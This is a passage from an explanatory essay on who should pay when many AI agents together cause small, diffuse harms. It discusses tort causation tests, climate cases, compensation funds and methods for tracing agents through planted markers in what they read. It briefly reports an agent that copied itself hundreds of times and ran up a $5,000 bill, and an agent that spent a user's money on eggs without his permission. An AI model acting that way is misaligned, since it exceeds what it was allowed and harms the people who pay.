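People may also take less care if someone else always pays. Shavell would reduce or refuse compensation to careless victims, so the volunteers would still have a reason to run their servers efficiently. But this doesn't control how much victims expose themselves to harm. In the driving example, pedestrians who know they will be fully compensated may walk along busy roads too often. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is therefore better when limiting injurers'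 activity matters more than limiting victims' activity. That is true of the timetable service, since people benefit from it and the volunteers have no reason to offer less of it.

Operators might take less care too if the developer of scaffold A paid for all the harm. Someone could set an agent to check every second and leave the developer to pay. Herbosch makes a similar point about a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. The developer could respond by charging for each check or limiting how many an agent can make.

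Careful people do less harm and therefore pay less under strict liability. This mostly answers another complaint, that nobody gains by being careful if careful and careless people both have to pay. In one of Shavell's examples, a blasting firm can spend $1,000 on a barrier that prevents $5,000 of expected harm. If the firm is strictly liable, it gains $4,000 by building the barrier. The complaint is fairer against a flat tax or a system in which victims rarely sue.

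Strict liability could also discourage useful inventions. Weil replies that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, its developer and customers should be willing to pay for the harm. This assumes that the developer can charge for the benefits. Suppose a free scaffold brings its users $1 million of benefits a year and does $100,000 of harm. The developer earns nothing, so a bill for $100,000 would probably end the project even though it does far more good than harm. Herbosch thinks early AI products may have a similar problem, because much of their value will go to people who benefit from later versions.

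Mistakes by courts make this worse. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage socially useful businesses. They propose setting safety standards in advance and letting firms that comply pay less in damages, or sometimes nothing. Such a standard could protect the free scaffold, but the volunteers would again bear the burden that careful agents create. A fixed fee would also be predictable, and it would compensate the volunteers.

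Liability doesn't imply blame, and it seems fairer to charge the people who benefit from the service, even if they did nothing wrong, than the volunteers who run it. The legal scholar George Fletcher thought strict liability was appropriate only when one side endangers the other, not when both impose similar risks on each other, as drivers do. By that standard the timetable operators have little reason to complain, because the volunteers pose no such risk to them. Each operator would pay 0.4 cents a day for a service that costs that much to provide, which is hardly a punishment. It would be much harder to justify making one operator, or the developer of scaffold A, pay the whole $2,000.

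## How can the law divide a harm among many contributors?

Courts sometimes make one party pay for a harm that many people caused. But before deciding how much anyone owes, a court has to decide who caused the harm, and the usual test can lead to the absurd conclusion that nobody did.

### Where the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test, a person's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that conduct. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), then still a draft, this test resolves most questions of causation. The test works for the volunteers' daily bill but fails for the overdetermined outage, which would still have happened if any one operator had been absent.

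In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway negligently started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. If the other fire was big enough to do all the damage, the railway would not be liable under the but-for test, because the property would have burned without the railway's fire. The Minnesota court still held the railway liable for the full loss because its fire was a "material or substantial" element in it. Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) describes the case as the standard authority for holding someone liable when another cause would have been enough to produce the harm.

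The first two Restatements turned this idea into the "substantial factor" test. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, defends a narrow version, in which each cause must be enough by itself to produce the harm and the defendant's must be roughly as large as the other. In one Florida case, two bullets hit a police officer a split second apart, one through a supposedly bulletproof vest and the other below it. Either wound would have killed him. The appeal court held that the vest's failure could still count as a cause of his death, although the manufacturer won on another ground.

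But many courts used the phrase "substantial factor" loosely, whenever several causes made a case difficult, and it gives a jury no guidance on what counts as substantial. The Third Restatement dropped it. Garmisa (2021) reports in *Court critiques the substantial fact* that the highest court in Massachusetts has since returned to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

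Even the narrow version fails when there are many small contributors. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mills each put a little sewage into a creek in New York State, and the stench made a landowner's property useless. No mill's sewage could have caused this alone, and the creek would still have stunk if any one mill had stopped. The judge wrote, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." Robertson explains that the court treated the mill owners as if they had acted together, because each knew what the combined sewage would do. Most operators in the timetable example don't know what their combined actions will do, so this reasoning would not apply to them.

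When two people each fail to take a precaution, each can also escape liability because of the other's failure. In a 1928 Alabama case, a company rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without trying to brake. Working brakes would not have helped because the driver didn't use them, and pressing the pedal would not have helped because the brakes didn't work. Under the court's reasoning, neither would have been liable. The same could happen if a developer left out a setting that limits an agent's checks and the operator would never have turned it on. The legal scholar William Prosser suggested that each wrongdoer should pay for having destroyed the victim's claim against the other, but Robertson found very little support for this among judges.

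### A river with seven polluters

In 1985, the law professor Richard Wright proposed a better test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that the test built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. As Wright states it in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), a condition contributed to an outcome if and only if it belonged to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that condition.

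Suppose a river becomes toxic at 5 units of a chemical, and seven firms, including a paper mill, each add one unit on the same day.

1. All seven firms together add 7 units, so the river is toxic.
2. Without the paper mill there would be 6 units and the river would still be toxic. The mill fails the but-for test.
3. The mill's one unit would not make the river toxic by itself, so the mill was not sufficient either.
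4. The mill and any four of the other firms add 5 units, which is just enough.
5. If we take the mill out of that group, 4 units remain, which is too little. The mill was necessary for that group to be sufficient, so it was a cause.

The mill belongs to 15 of the 21 possible groups of five firms, as does each of the other six firms, so all seven caused the river to become toxic. Under both Wright's test and Torpman's, every operator whose agent was running when the timetable service crashed was a cause of the outage.

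The order of events can change who counts as a cause. If five firms released their chemical on Monday and killed all the fish, two firms that released theirs on Tuesday did not kill any, even though their units would have been enough to replace two of Monday's. Likewise, an operator who launched an agent after the timetable service had crashed did not cause the crash, though the agent may have delayed the recovery.

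Causation is more controversial when the contributors differ in size. Suppose 5 units make a river toxic, and one firm adds 5 while another adds 2. The large firm could have made the river toxic alone, but Wright would still count the small firm as a cause, because its 2 units and "at least 3" from the large firm make a sufficient set. Robertson objects that this imagines only part of the large firm's conduct, when courts should change only what the defendant did wrong and leave the other facts as they were. Wright's answer is better. If five separate companies had each added one of the large firm's units, the small firm would plainly have been a cause, and it is hard to see why a merger of those five should change that.

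Section 27 of the Third Restatement adopts much of this approach. If each of several acts would have caused the harm alone, each counts as a cause. A comment extends the rule to acts that are sufficient only in combination. The U.S. Supreme Court repeats the Restatement's example of three people who independently lean on a parked car and push it off a cliff. Each person's push counts as a cause, even though any two would have been enough. Robertson wrote in 2009 that he had found no court decision using this approach, but Wright reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) that courts increasingly accept his test once they know about it.

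How much someone owes for a harm they helped cause may depend on whether the other causes were wrongful. Under a later Restatement rule summarised in Sebok's *Damages*, if two wrongful causes do the same damage at the same time, both parties are liable for all or part of it. But a rail strike might send enough human visitors to crash the timetable service at the same moment that scaffold A's agents would have crashed it anyway. Under the *Anderson* rule, a negligent developer would then owe the whole $1,000,000. Michael Green, who helped to draft the Third Restatement, thinks such a defendant should owe nothing, since the victims would have suffered the same loss from an innocent cause. Robertson would keep the *Anderson* rule because dozens of courts have relied on it.

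### Harms made only of trivial contributions

Wright's test counts even a tiny contribution as a cause. Robertson illustrates this difficulty with eight people who carelessly lean on a car at a mountain viewpoint. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed to push it over the edge, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Any three of the others supply only 99%, so adding Harriet's 1% provides just enough force, and the test counts her as a cause of the car's destruction.

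Harriet is not liable under Section 36 of the Restatement, which exempts anyone whose negligence made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes that together produced a harm. The official comment describes a contribution that "pales by comparison to the other contributions". Robertson agrees with the result but not the reasoning, because no ordinary person would say that Harriet did any harm in the first place.

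The exclusion makes sense when somebody else did most of the damage. But in the outage, a set of 40,000 agents was just enough to crash the service, and each supplied 0.0025% of the load. Suppose all the operators were negligent. If a court compares one agent's contribution with that of the other 39,999 combined, it is far more trivial than Harriet's push, so every operator is excluded and nobody is liable. If the court compares it with each of the others separately, the contributions are equal and nobody is excluded.

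The first comparison also has the strange consequence that adding careless operators can excuse all of them. Section 36 applies only where the contributions were more than enough to cause the harm. If exactly 40,000 agents had been running, the service would have survived without any one of them, so each operator would be a cause under the ordinary but-for test and could not use the exclusion. If 10,000 more careless operators joined, all 50,000 could use it. Courts should therefore compare contributors with one another when a harm has no large contributors. The Restatement's notes, which the Supreme Court quotes, call it "obviously untenable" to conclude that none of two dozen small contributions was a cause.

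In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a woman whose uncle had abused her as a child sought compensation from a man convicted of possessing two images of the abuse. Thousands of other people had viewed such images of her, so nobody could show that she would have suffered any less without his offence. The Court called tests like Wright's "a kind of legal fiction", but accepted the principle behind them, since otherwise people harmed by many wrongdoers would be worse off than people harmed by one.

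The Supreme Court still refused to make Paroline pay for all of the victim's losses, which ran to millions of dollars. His part was very minor compared with everyone else's combined, and with that of individual offenders such as distributors. According to SCOTUSblog's *Paroline v. United States*, the Court held that defendants should answer for their own conduct, not other people's. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2014) quotes the Court as requiring a "reasonable and circumscribed" amount, a standard that gives a trial judge very little help in choosing a number.

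If a court treats the developer of scaffold A as one contributor with 30,000 agents, the contribution of an operator using other software looks trivial by either comparison. That is sensible if the developer pays for the whole outage, but if it pays only its 60% share, the victims go uncompensated for the other $400,000.

### When nobody knows whose act did the damage

In the river example, every firm contributed to the harm, but sometimes only one person did the damage and the victim can't tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show which gun it came from. Each hunter was equally likely to have fired it, so Summers couldn't meet the usual standard of showing that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California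 ruled that each hunter had to prove that he hadn't caused it. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

The American Law Institute generalises the rule in section 28. The burden of proof moves to the defendants if the victim sues everyone who carelessly exposed them to the risk, proves that at least one of them caused the harm, and can't reasonably be expected to prove which. A victim who could sue two hunters could not realistically sue thousands of anonymous operators.

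*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on her mother's use of the drug decades earlier, but she couldn't identify the maker. About 200 companies had sold DES, so any one of them probably hadn't caused her injury. The same California court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. A company with 20% of the market would owe $200,000 of a $1,000,000 award. A company might pay some people it never harmed, but over many lawsuits it should pay for roughly the harm it did.

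Market share is a good measure only when every unit sold is equally dangerous. Suppose a scaffold has 10% of the agents in use, and its agents check websites ten times as often as others. Those agents cause about 53% of the load, so charging the scaffold 10% of the cost would be far too lenient. Each scaffold's share of the volunteers' traffic would be a better measure. Robertson notes that the Restatement's drafters described market-share liability as of "declining significance".

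In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Scientists couldn't determine whose asbestos had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable in full. If fibres from different employers acted together, the cancer may have been overdetermined, and *Causation in personal injury after (and before) Sienkiewicz* (2018) argues that Wright's test suits such cases better than the but-for test.

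Four years later, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords held each employer liable only for its share of the risk. An employer responsible for 20% of the exposure would pay £40,000 of a £200,000 loss. Many old employers and their insurers had gone out of business, so dying workers and their families would have lost much of their compensation. Within months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma, so that surviving employers, rather than victims, bore the shares of those that couldn't pay.

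These cases are exceptions. English claimants otherwise have to prove that the defendant's wrong left them worse off, or that someone else's wrong would have caused the same loss, as the legal scholar Sandy Steel explained in a 2011 email discussion with Wright, *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies*. The cases also don't quite fit the timetable service. The volunteers already know that every agent adds to their costs, but they don't know who runs the agents, and *Summers* and *Fairchild* can't help someone who has nobody to sue. *Sindell* is more useful because it allows a claim against the known maker of a product without having to find the particular unit that did the harm.

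### Dividing the timetable loss

If a legislature lets the volunteers claim the $730,000 that agents cost them each year, the amount they recover will depend on how the law divides that sum among the contributors.

| Rule | Developer of scaffold A owes | Each operator owes | Volunteers probably recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $730,000 | Up to $730,000, if the volunteers sue that operator instead | $730,000 |
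| Liability by share, with the developer answering for its agents | $438,000 | $14.60, for the 20,000 operators using other software | $438,000 |
| Liability by share, with every operator answering for their own agent | Nothing | $14.60 | Almost nothing |

Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of those liable. A developer that paid all $730,000 could seek the operators' $292,000 share, but it would have to pursue 20,000 of them for $14.60 each. The rule therefore moves the uncollectable part of the loss from the volunteers to the developer.

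Joint and several liability is much harsher on an operator, who could in theory have to pay 50,000 times the cost of one agent. Robertson notes that many US states have limited the rule. In Texas, for example, a defendant generally has to pay the whole amount only if the jury assigns it more than 50% of the responsibility. If a jury assigned responsibility by load, the developer's 60% would exceed that threshold, and each operator's share would be far below it.

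A court would probably divide the volunteers' bill anyway, because it can use their server logs to work out how much each scaffold adds. Courts more often impose full liability when they can't divide the damage. In *Maddux v. Donaldson* (1961), two cars hit the same vehicle about 30 seconds apart, and nobody could tell which collision had caused which of a passenger's injuries. The Michigan Supreme Court held that if a jury couldn't divide the injuries, the second driver was liable for all of them. If the volunteers kept no logs, the developer might owe the whole bill unless it could prove its own share. The outage is harder to divide than the bill, since there was only one crash. That crash wouldn't have happened without the developer's agents, so the developer is also a but-for cause of the whole $1,000,000.

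Liability by share is a fairer way to split the bill, but the $438,000 still has to be divided between the developer and the operators who use scaffold A. Under negligence, the developer would owe only the $394,200 that its default causes. Strict liability could also cover the other $43,800, which is $1.46 per operator, though only a developer could practically pay it.

### Small shares of climate change

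Climate litigation is the closest tested precedent for making someone pay a small share of a harm with millions of contributors. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru, feared that a glacial lake swollen by meltwater would flood his house. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for its share of the cost of protecting the house. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts RWE's share of emissions since the Industrial Revolution at 0.38%, which would make its share of the cost about €17,000.

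The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the risk of flooding would remain without RWE's emissions, which is the but-for excuse. The court added that everyone's emissions mix in the air, and that even a major emitter makes very little difference.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this reasoning in May 2025. It held that RWE's emissions, as Lliuya described them, were a necessary condition of the harm even though there were other contributors. This is easier to accept for the glacier's melting, which builds up gradually, than for a flood, which may happen with or without RWE. The court also held that the significance of a contribution depends on how it compares with other contributors' shares, not on its percentage of the total. RWE's share was significant by that standard, since one study ranked it 42nd among the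 world's largest carbon producers. The company could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and its government permits were no defence against a neighbour's claim, even if the neighbour was in Peru.

Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood threatening his house within 30 years at only 1%. The court therefore never had to decide on evidence how much RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. The court's statements about small shares were not needed for the result and don't bind other courts, according to Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025).

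Under the Hamm court's comparison, the developer of scaffold A would easily be liable. A company running 190 of the 50,000 agents would have the same 0.38% share as RWE and owe $2,774 a year. It is less clear that someone running a single agent would owe $14.60. The court found RWE's contribution significant because RWE was much larger than most emitters, and it did not say that an average emitter would be liable. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service, explains that only contributions that considerably increase the risk count.

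In March 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a demand that a carmaker stop selling cars with combustion engines. The headnote to *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2026) states that individual firms and consumers have no binding emission budgets. This finding concerns how much a firm may emit and leaves open whether it must pay for the damage. In Switzerland, four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have sued the cement company Holcim over its 0.42% share of emissions.

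The International Court of Justice considered countries' responsibilities for climate change in a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025. It treated the wrongful act as a country's breach of its duties, such as failing to regulate private emitters with due care, rather than the emissions themselves. The court accepted that scientists can work out each country's share of total emissions, and that an injured country can hold any one responsible country to account even if others are also responsible. A claim for compensation still requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage. The court thought this link was harder to show for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible, and left it to be judged case by case.

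The opinion sets no minimum share, and it doesn't calculate what any country owes or address whether a company or an individual has to pay. Its most useful idea for diffuse harms is that a government can be at fault for leaving many small private contributors unregulated.

### Losses too small to sue over

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". But if the same fault cost a million customers that much each, they would lose $31.43 million in total.

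When each person's loss is too small to justify a separate lawsuit, a class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. It would suit 100,000 people who each paid $20 to recover photos that a defective agent had deleted. In the European Union, approved consumer organisations can bring similar lawsuits. But a company's customers may have signed away the right to join one. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which began with a $30.22 charge for sales tax, the US Supreme Court enforced a contract that made customers bring their disputes one at a time in private arbitration. Third parties haven't signed such contracts, so they are in a better position to join a class action.

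Class actions help many victims sue one defendant, but the volunteers are one victim with 50,000 possible defendants. US federal rules also allow a lawsuit against a class of defendants, a few of whom represent the rest, but such cases are rare. The operators would need fair representation, and somebody would still have to collect $14.60 from each. If scaffold A's default burdened thousands of small websites, their owners could use an ordinary class action to sue its developer together.

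Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. A government can sue to stop it and to have the damage repaired, and a defendant can't avoid liability just because others contributed. In California, several local governments used this law to make three companies help pay for removing lead paint from old homes. Other courts have been wary of extending it. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought public nuisance should not cover the sale of lawful products. The timetable service would also be a difficult case, since travellers have no general right to a free website that volunteers choose to run.

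A regulator can act even when each victim has too little at stake to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices that cause substantial injury to consumers, and its policy since 1980 has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the harm, and the harm must outweigh the benefits. An order to change scaffold A's default could save the volunteers $394,200 a year without anyone identifying any operator. However, the Commission might doubt that a charity's server costs count as injury to consumers, and the order would not necessarily repay past losses.

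Haykel describes no-fault compensation funds as a "net" that can pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People who suffer a listed injury soon after a vaccination don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, or even that the vaccine caused the injury. Congress changed the law after *Paroline*, and since 2018 victims like the woman in that case have been able to choose a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a fund that convicted offenders pay into. They don't have to show how much harm any one offender did.

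A levy on scaffold developers could match the access fee of 0.1 cents a request and raise the $2,000 a day that the timetable service's volunteers lose. Lawmakers could let the fund cover losses that courts usually refuse to compensate, such as the volunteers' purely financial loss or the evenings curl's maintainers spend on reports.

A fund would still have to decide which losses to cover and how much to pay for each, and a curl maintainer's lost evening has no obvious price. Some developers might also hide their agents' requests to avoid the levy, and those who reported honestly would then pay for those who didn't.

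## Can a harm be traced to the people behind the agents?

Even if the law let the volunteers recover their losses, they would need to know whom to sue. If each of the 50,000 agents makes 40 requests a day, the volunteers' logs record 2 million requests a day, with the time and network address of each. The logs may also show which scaffold sent a request, but not who was operating it. Courts have occasionally held companies liable in proportion to their market share when nobody could identify the one at fault, but in most claims the plaintiff must identify the party at fault.

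### Why tracing is hard

No single party has all the evidence. Chocron and colleagues explain that a website's owner can see an agent's requests, but not which company's model it uses or whose account pays for it. The model provider has records for each account, but can't easily tell which of its many simultaneous sessions led to a complaint. The evidence was also split in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

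Investigators can trace a serious incident by combining logs, payment records and court orders, but nobody would repeat that work 50,000 times over a harm of 4 cents a day.

A website's operator may not know that a visitor is an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future* (2026) that people often give agents their own passwords, which lets the agents pass as their users.

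Agents can also hand work to other agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

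In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan adds that an agent may choose other agents to help it while the task is running. In that case, no human picked the combination, and the operator may not know which other agents took part. If 1,000 people's agents got their bus times through one trip-planning agent, the volunteers would see a single heavy user.

### Finding an account with a marked page

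Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an agent through what it reads. Someone plants a distinctive marker, or "canary", where the agent will read it, and the model provider searches its logs for that marker. An authorised body, such as the police or a hosting company's abuse team, asks the provider to search on the victim's behalf. For the timetable service, the method would have four steps.

1. The volunteers report an agent that is checking far too often. The authorised body puts a made-up reference code on the next page the agent fetches.
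2. The body notes when the agent fetched the page. It sends the code and a narrow period around that time to each participating model provider.
3. Each provider searches everything its models received during that period.
4. A provider that finds the code looks up the account. It can then warn the operator, slow down or suspend the account, or give the result to the authorised body.

This works only if the provider has logged the input, output, time, session and account for every call to its model. The provider searches only the sessions that were active at the time, so the search stays manageable even if the full log is very large. Operators don't have to register or identify themselves in advance.

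Exact codes work very well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests, the search recovered every code the researchers had placed in a conversation or a server's reply. But many agents strip down or summarise a web page before the model reads it, which can remove the code. When another AI model extracted the content first, the best markers still got through more than 60% of the time.

To trace operators who try to evade detection, Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning, such as a page's subject, layout and style. Any one of these properties appears on many ordinary pages, so the provider looks for a combination. For the results in the table, the researchers planted five properties and counted a session as a match if it contained at least three of them (for conversations) or four (for the other settings).

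| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Agents attacking test websites | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 1,000 unmarked web sessions were active during the search, about 106 of them would match, as well as the session the authorised body was looking for. Requiring all five properties would reduce the false matches to about 20, but would find only 86.3% of marked pages. A match is therefore a reason to investigate an account, but not to suspend it. The error rates could differ in practice because the researchers used computer-generated conversations, stored web pages and test websites rather than a provider's live traffic. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

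The method fails if the agent never reads the marked page, or if the provider has deleted its logs or won't cooperate. It also fails if the operator runs the model on a private machine, because then no provider has a log. Operators who rewrite what their agents read can defeat exact codes and sometimes the other markers.

Few operators in the timetable example have a reason to hide, so exact codes would probably identify most of those whose models run on a provider's servers. But the method is designed for an agent that somebody has noticed doing harm, and none of the 50,000 agents stands out. The volunteers might learn more by marking a random sample of requests. Suppose they marked 500, and the providers could tell from their logs which scaffold had sent each one. If 300 came from scaffold A, the volunteers would know that it caused about 60% of the traffic, give or take 4 percentage points,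 without learning any operator's name.

### Harms that no single record shows

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* is about harms that build up over weeks or months without any single event looking wrong. For example, people who delegate more and more decisions to an agent may gradually lose real choices, and slight biases in many small decisions can add up to serious discrimination. An auditor who examined one request to the timetable service would find a cost of a tenth of a cent. The auditor would have to link all of an agent's requests to find the $14.60 it costs in a year, and link the records of all 50,000 agents to find the $730,000.

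"Provenance" here means a record of how an outcome came about and who was behind each part of it. The proposed records would contain:

- a map of the models, tools and agents involved, and of how they affect one another
- the person or firm behind each component
- evidence of how much each party contributed to the harm
- what each party knew at the time, or should have foreseen

The paper defines a party's contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

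contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had that party's decisions been removed)

The party's share of responsibility is proportional to this number if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have prevented the problem through standards, monitoring or compensation but failed to.

For gradual harms, researchers would have to estimate how a whole population's choices would have differed without the system, because comparing one run of an agent with and without a particular party isn't enough. The paper leaves the method for making this estimate to future work.

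Its own experiments test something narrower. The researchers trained monitors to read an agent's steps and predict whether it would fail at its own task, and these did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. One warning sign was an agent that kept clicking without typing anything. But an agent that checks the timetable 40 times a day is succeeding at its task, so these monitors would probably not flag it.

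### Records of handoffs and identities for agents

Anita Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record every time one agent hands work to another. It would state which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify and trace to its developer, since even a perfect log is of little use if nobody knows who made the agents in it. (A third proposal concerns how the firms should divide liability.)

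These records would help the traveller with the wrong ticket more than they would help the timetable volunteers. An agent that fetches a web page isn't handing work to another agent, so the rule wouldn't require a record. The identity would be more useful if agents had to show it to websites. It would then lead the volunteers to the developer of scaffold A rather than to the operators, but the developer is the one who can change the default.

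Kühlewind and Birkholz would include websites and other services in the system. The user, the agent and the service would each record their own part, and a shared identifier would link the records. They recommend storing an agent's records separately from the agent, because an agent's own log of its actions can't prove to outsiders what happened.

Standards for all this are at an early stage. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible NIST project on identifying agents, controlling what they may do and logging their actions. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST staff published a set of design principles in October, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). But in November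 the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments to help decide the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

The NIST project will begin with agents that businesses run on their own systems. The volunteers deal only with outside agents, and Booth and colleagues say the first phase won't cover those from untrusted sources, although later phases might.

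The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has made even less progress. In July 2026 it declined Kühlewind's proposed session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. It held a session in November, but the IETF agenda lists it as a preliminary discussion of scope, not a working group meeting. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is an individual draft with no official standing.

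### Privacy, secrecy and expense

Records that make agents traceable can also expose the people who use them. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) compares what an observer might learn from somebody's visits to several airline websites with what they might learn from that person's instructions to an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If different services could link an agent's activities to one another and to its user, they could learn a great deal about that person's life.

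Flanagan points out that a service can learn that a visitor is an agent without learning who its user is. An agent can also prove that it has permission to do something without revealing who gave it. Number plates offer a similar compromise, since anyone can report a car but only some people can look up its owner. Chocron and colleagues' method is similar, because the search takes place inside the provider and the authorised body sees nothing from unrelated sessions. But the provider still has to keep logs of what people's agents read and wrote, and someone could steal or misuse them.

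A record of every instruction that a firm's agent sends to other firms' agents could show competitors how the firm works and which suppliers it uses. Each firm could instead keep its own records and give an outside body only a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would reveal any later change. A court could then order the firm to produce a record and check it against the fingerprint.

Detailed records may also cost too much for small harms. The timetable agents make 730 million requests a year. If recording and storing each request cost 0.01 cents, the records would cost $73,000 a year, a tenth of the cost of the harm. A daily total for each agent would be far cheaper and enough to divide the bill.

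*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* acknowledges the objection that provenance requirements favour large companies. It replies that lack of trust is the main obstacle to adopting agents, so better records should increase adoption. That may be true for a company that sells agents to banks, but a hobbyist who gives a scaffold away earns nothing from users' trust. A rule could exempt small developers, but a hobbyist's scaffold can run thousands of agents, so it would be better to base the exemption on traffic than on income.

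People can also avoid a provider's logs by running a model on their own machine. Chocron and colleagues think most capable agents will keep using providers' models, which are stronger and more convenient, and few people would buy hardware just to hide 4 cents a day. For the rest, a website could limit or refuse agents that don't identify themselves. This would protect the volunteers without tracing, but it might also shut out people who have good reasons for privacy, and humans the website mistakes for agents.

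### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose the volunteers obtain a perfect record that lists every operator by name, each with 14,600 requests a year and a cost of $14.60. Two operators with identical entries may still deserve different treatment. One might be a disabled traveller who needs to know at once when a step-free bus is cancelled, while the other might have stopped reading the results months ago. More detailed records could reveal this difference, but someone would still have to decide how much the traveller's need counts against the volunteers' costs. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* accepts that people must make such judgments and argues that they should at least make them openly.

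The paper's formula also has trouble with overdetermined harms such as the outage. Like the but-for test, it gives every operator a contribution of zero, though it gives the developer of scaffold A a nonzero one. But if five scaffolds ran 10,000 agents each, removing any one scaffold would still leave the 40,000 agents needed for a crash. Every developer's contribution would then be zero too, and all the responsibility would fall on institutions. Applying Wright's test to the same records would show that everyone helped cause the crash.

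Some losses arise only from the way agents interact. Suppose agents on scaffold A get their bus times from another firm's trip planner. When the timetable service doesn't respond, scaffold A tries the planner three times, and the planner tries the service three times for each of those attempts, so one question leads to nine requests. If the agents ask 10,000 questions during an outage, the volunteers pay for 90,000 requests instead of 10,000, or $90 instead of $10.

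Each firm's repeated attempts would have added $20 without the other's. The remaining $40 of the extra $80 exists only because both firms' software tries again. If a court charged each firm the amount that the volunteers would have saved without its repeated attempts, each would owe $60, making $120 for an $80 loss. If the court charged each firm only what its attempts would have added alone, the volunteers would recover $40. Splitting the loss equally seems fair if neither firm knew what the other's software did, but less fair if the volunteers had warned one firm and it could have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

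## Can the AI agents themselves be to blame?

The agent that launched hundreds of copies of itself ran up a $5,000 bill for the volunteers in one night. If a human employee had run up that bill, most people would blame the employee. But if the agent can't be to blame and the people behind it have good excuses, it seems that nobody is to blame.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. He was writing about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. His argument has five steps.

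1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine sometimes does harm that its makers and operators could neither predict nor prevent, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since they built it.
3. The makers and operators therefore don't deserve blame for that harm.
4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can.
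5. So nobody deserves blame.

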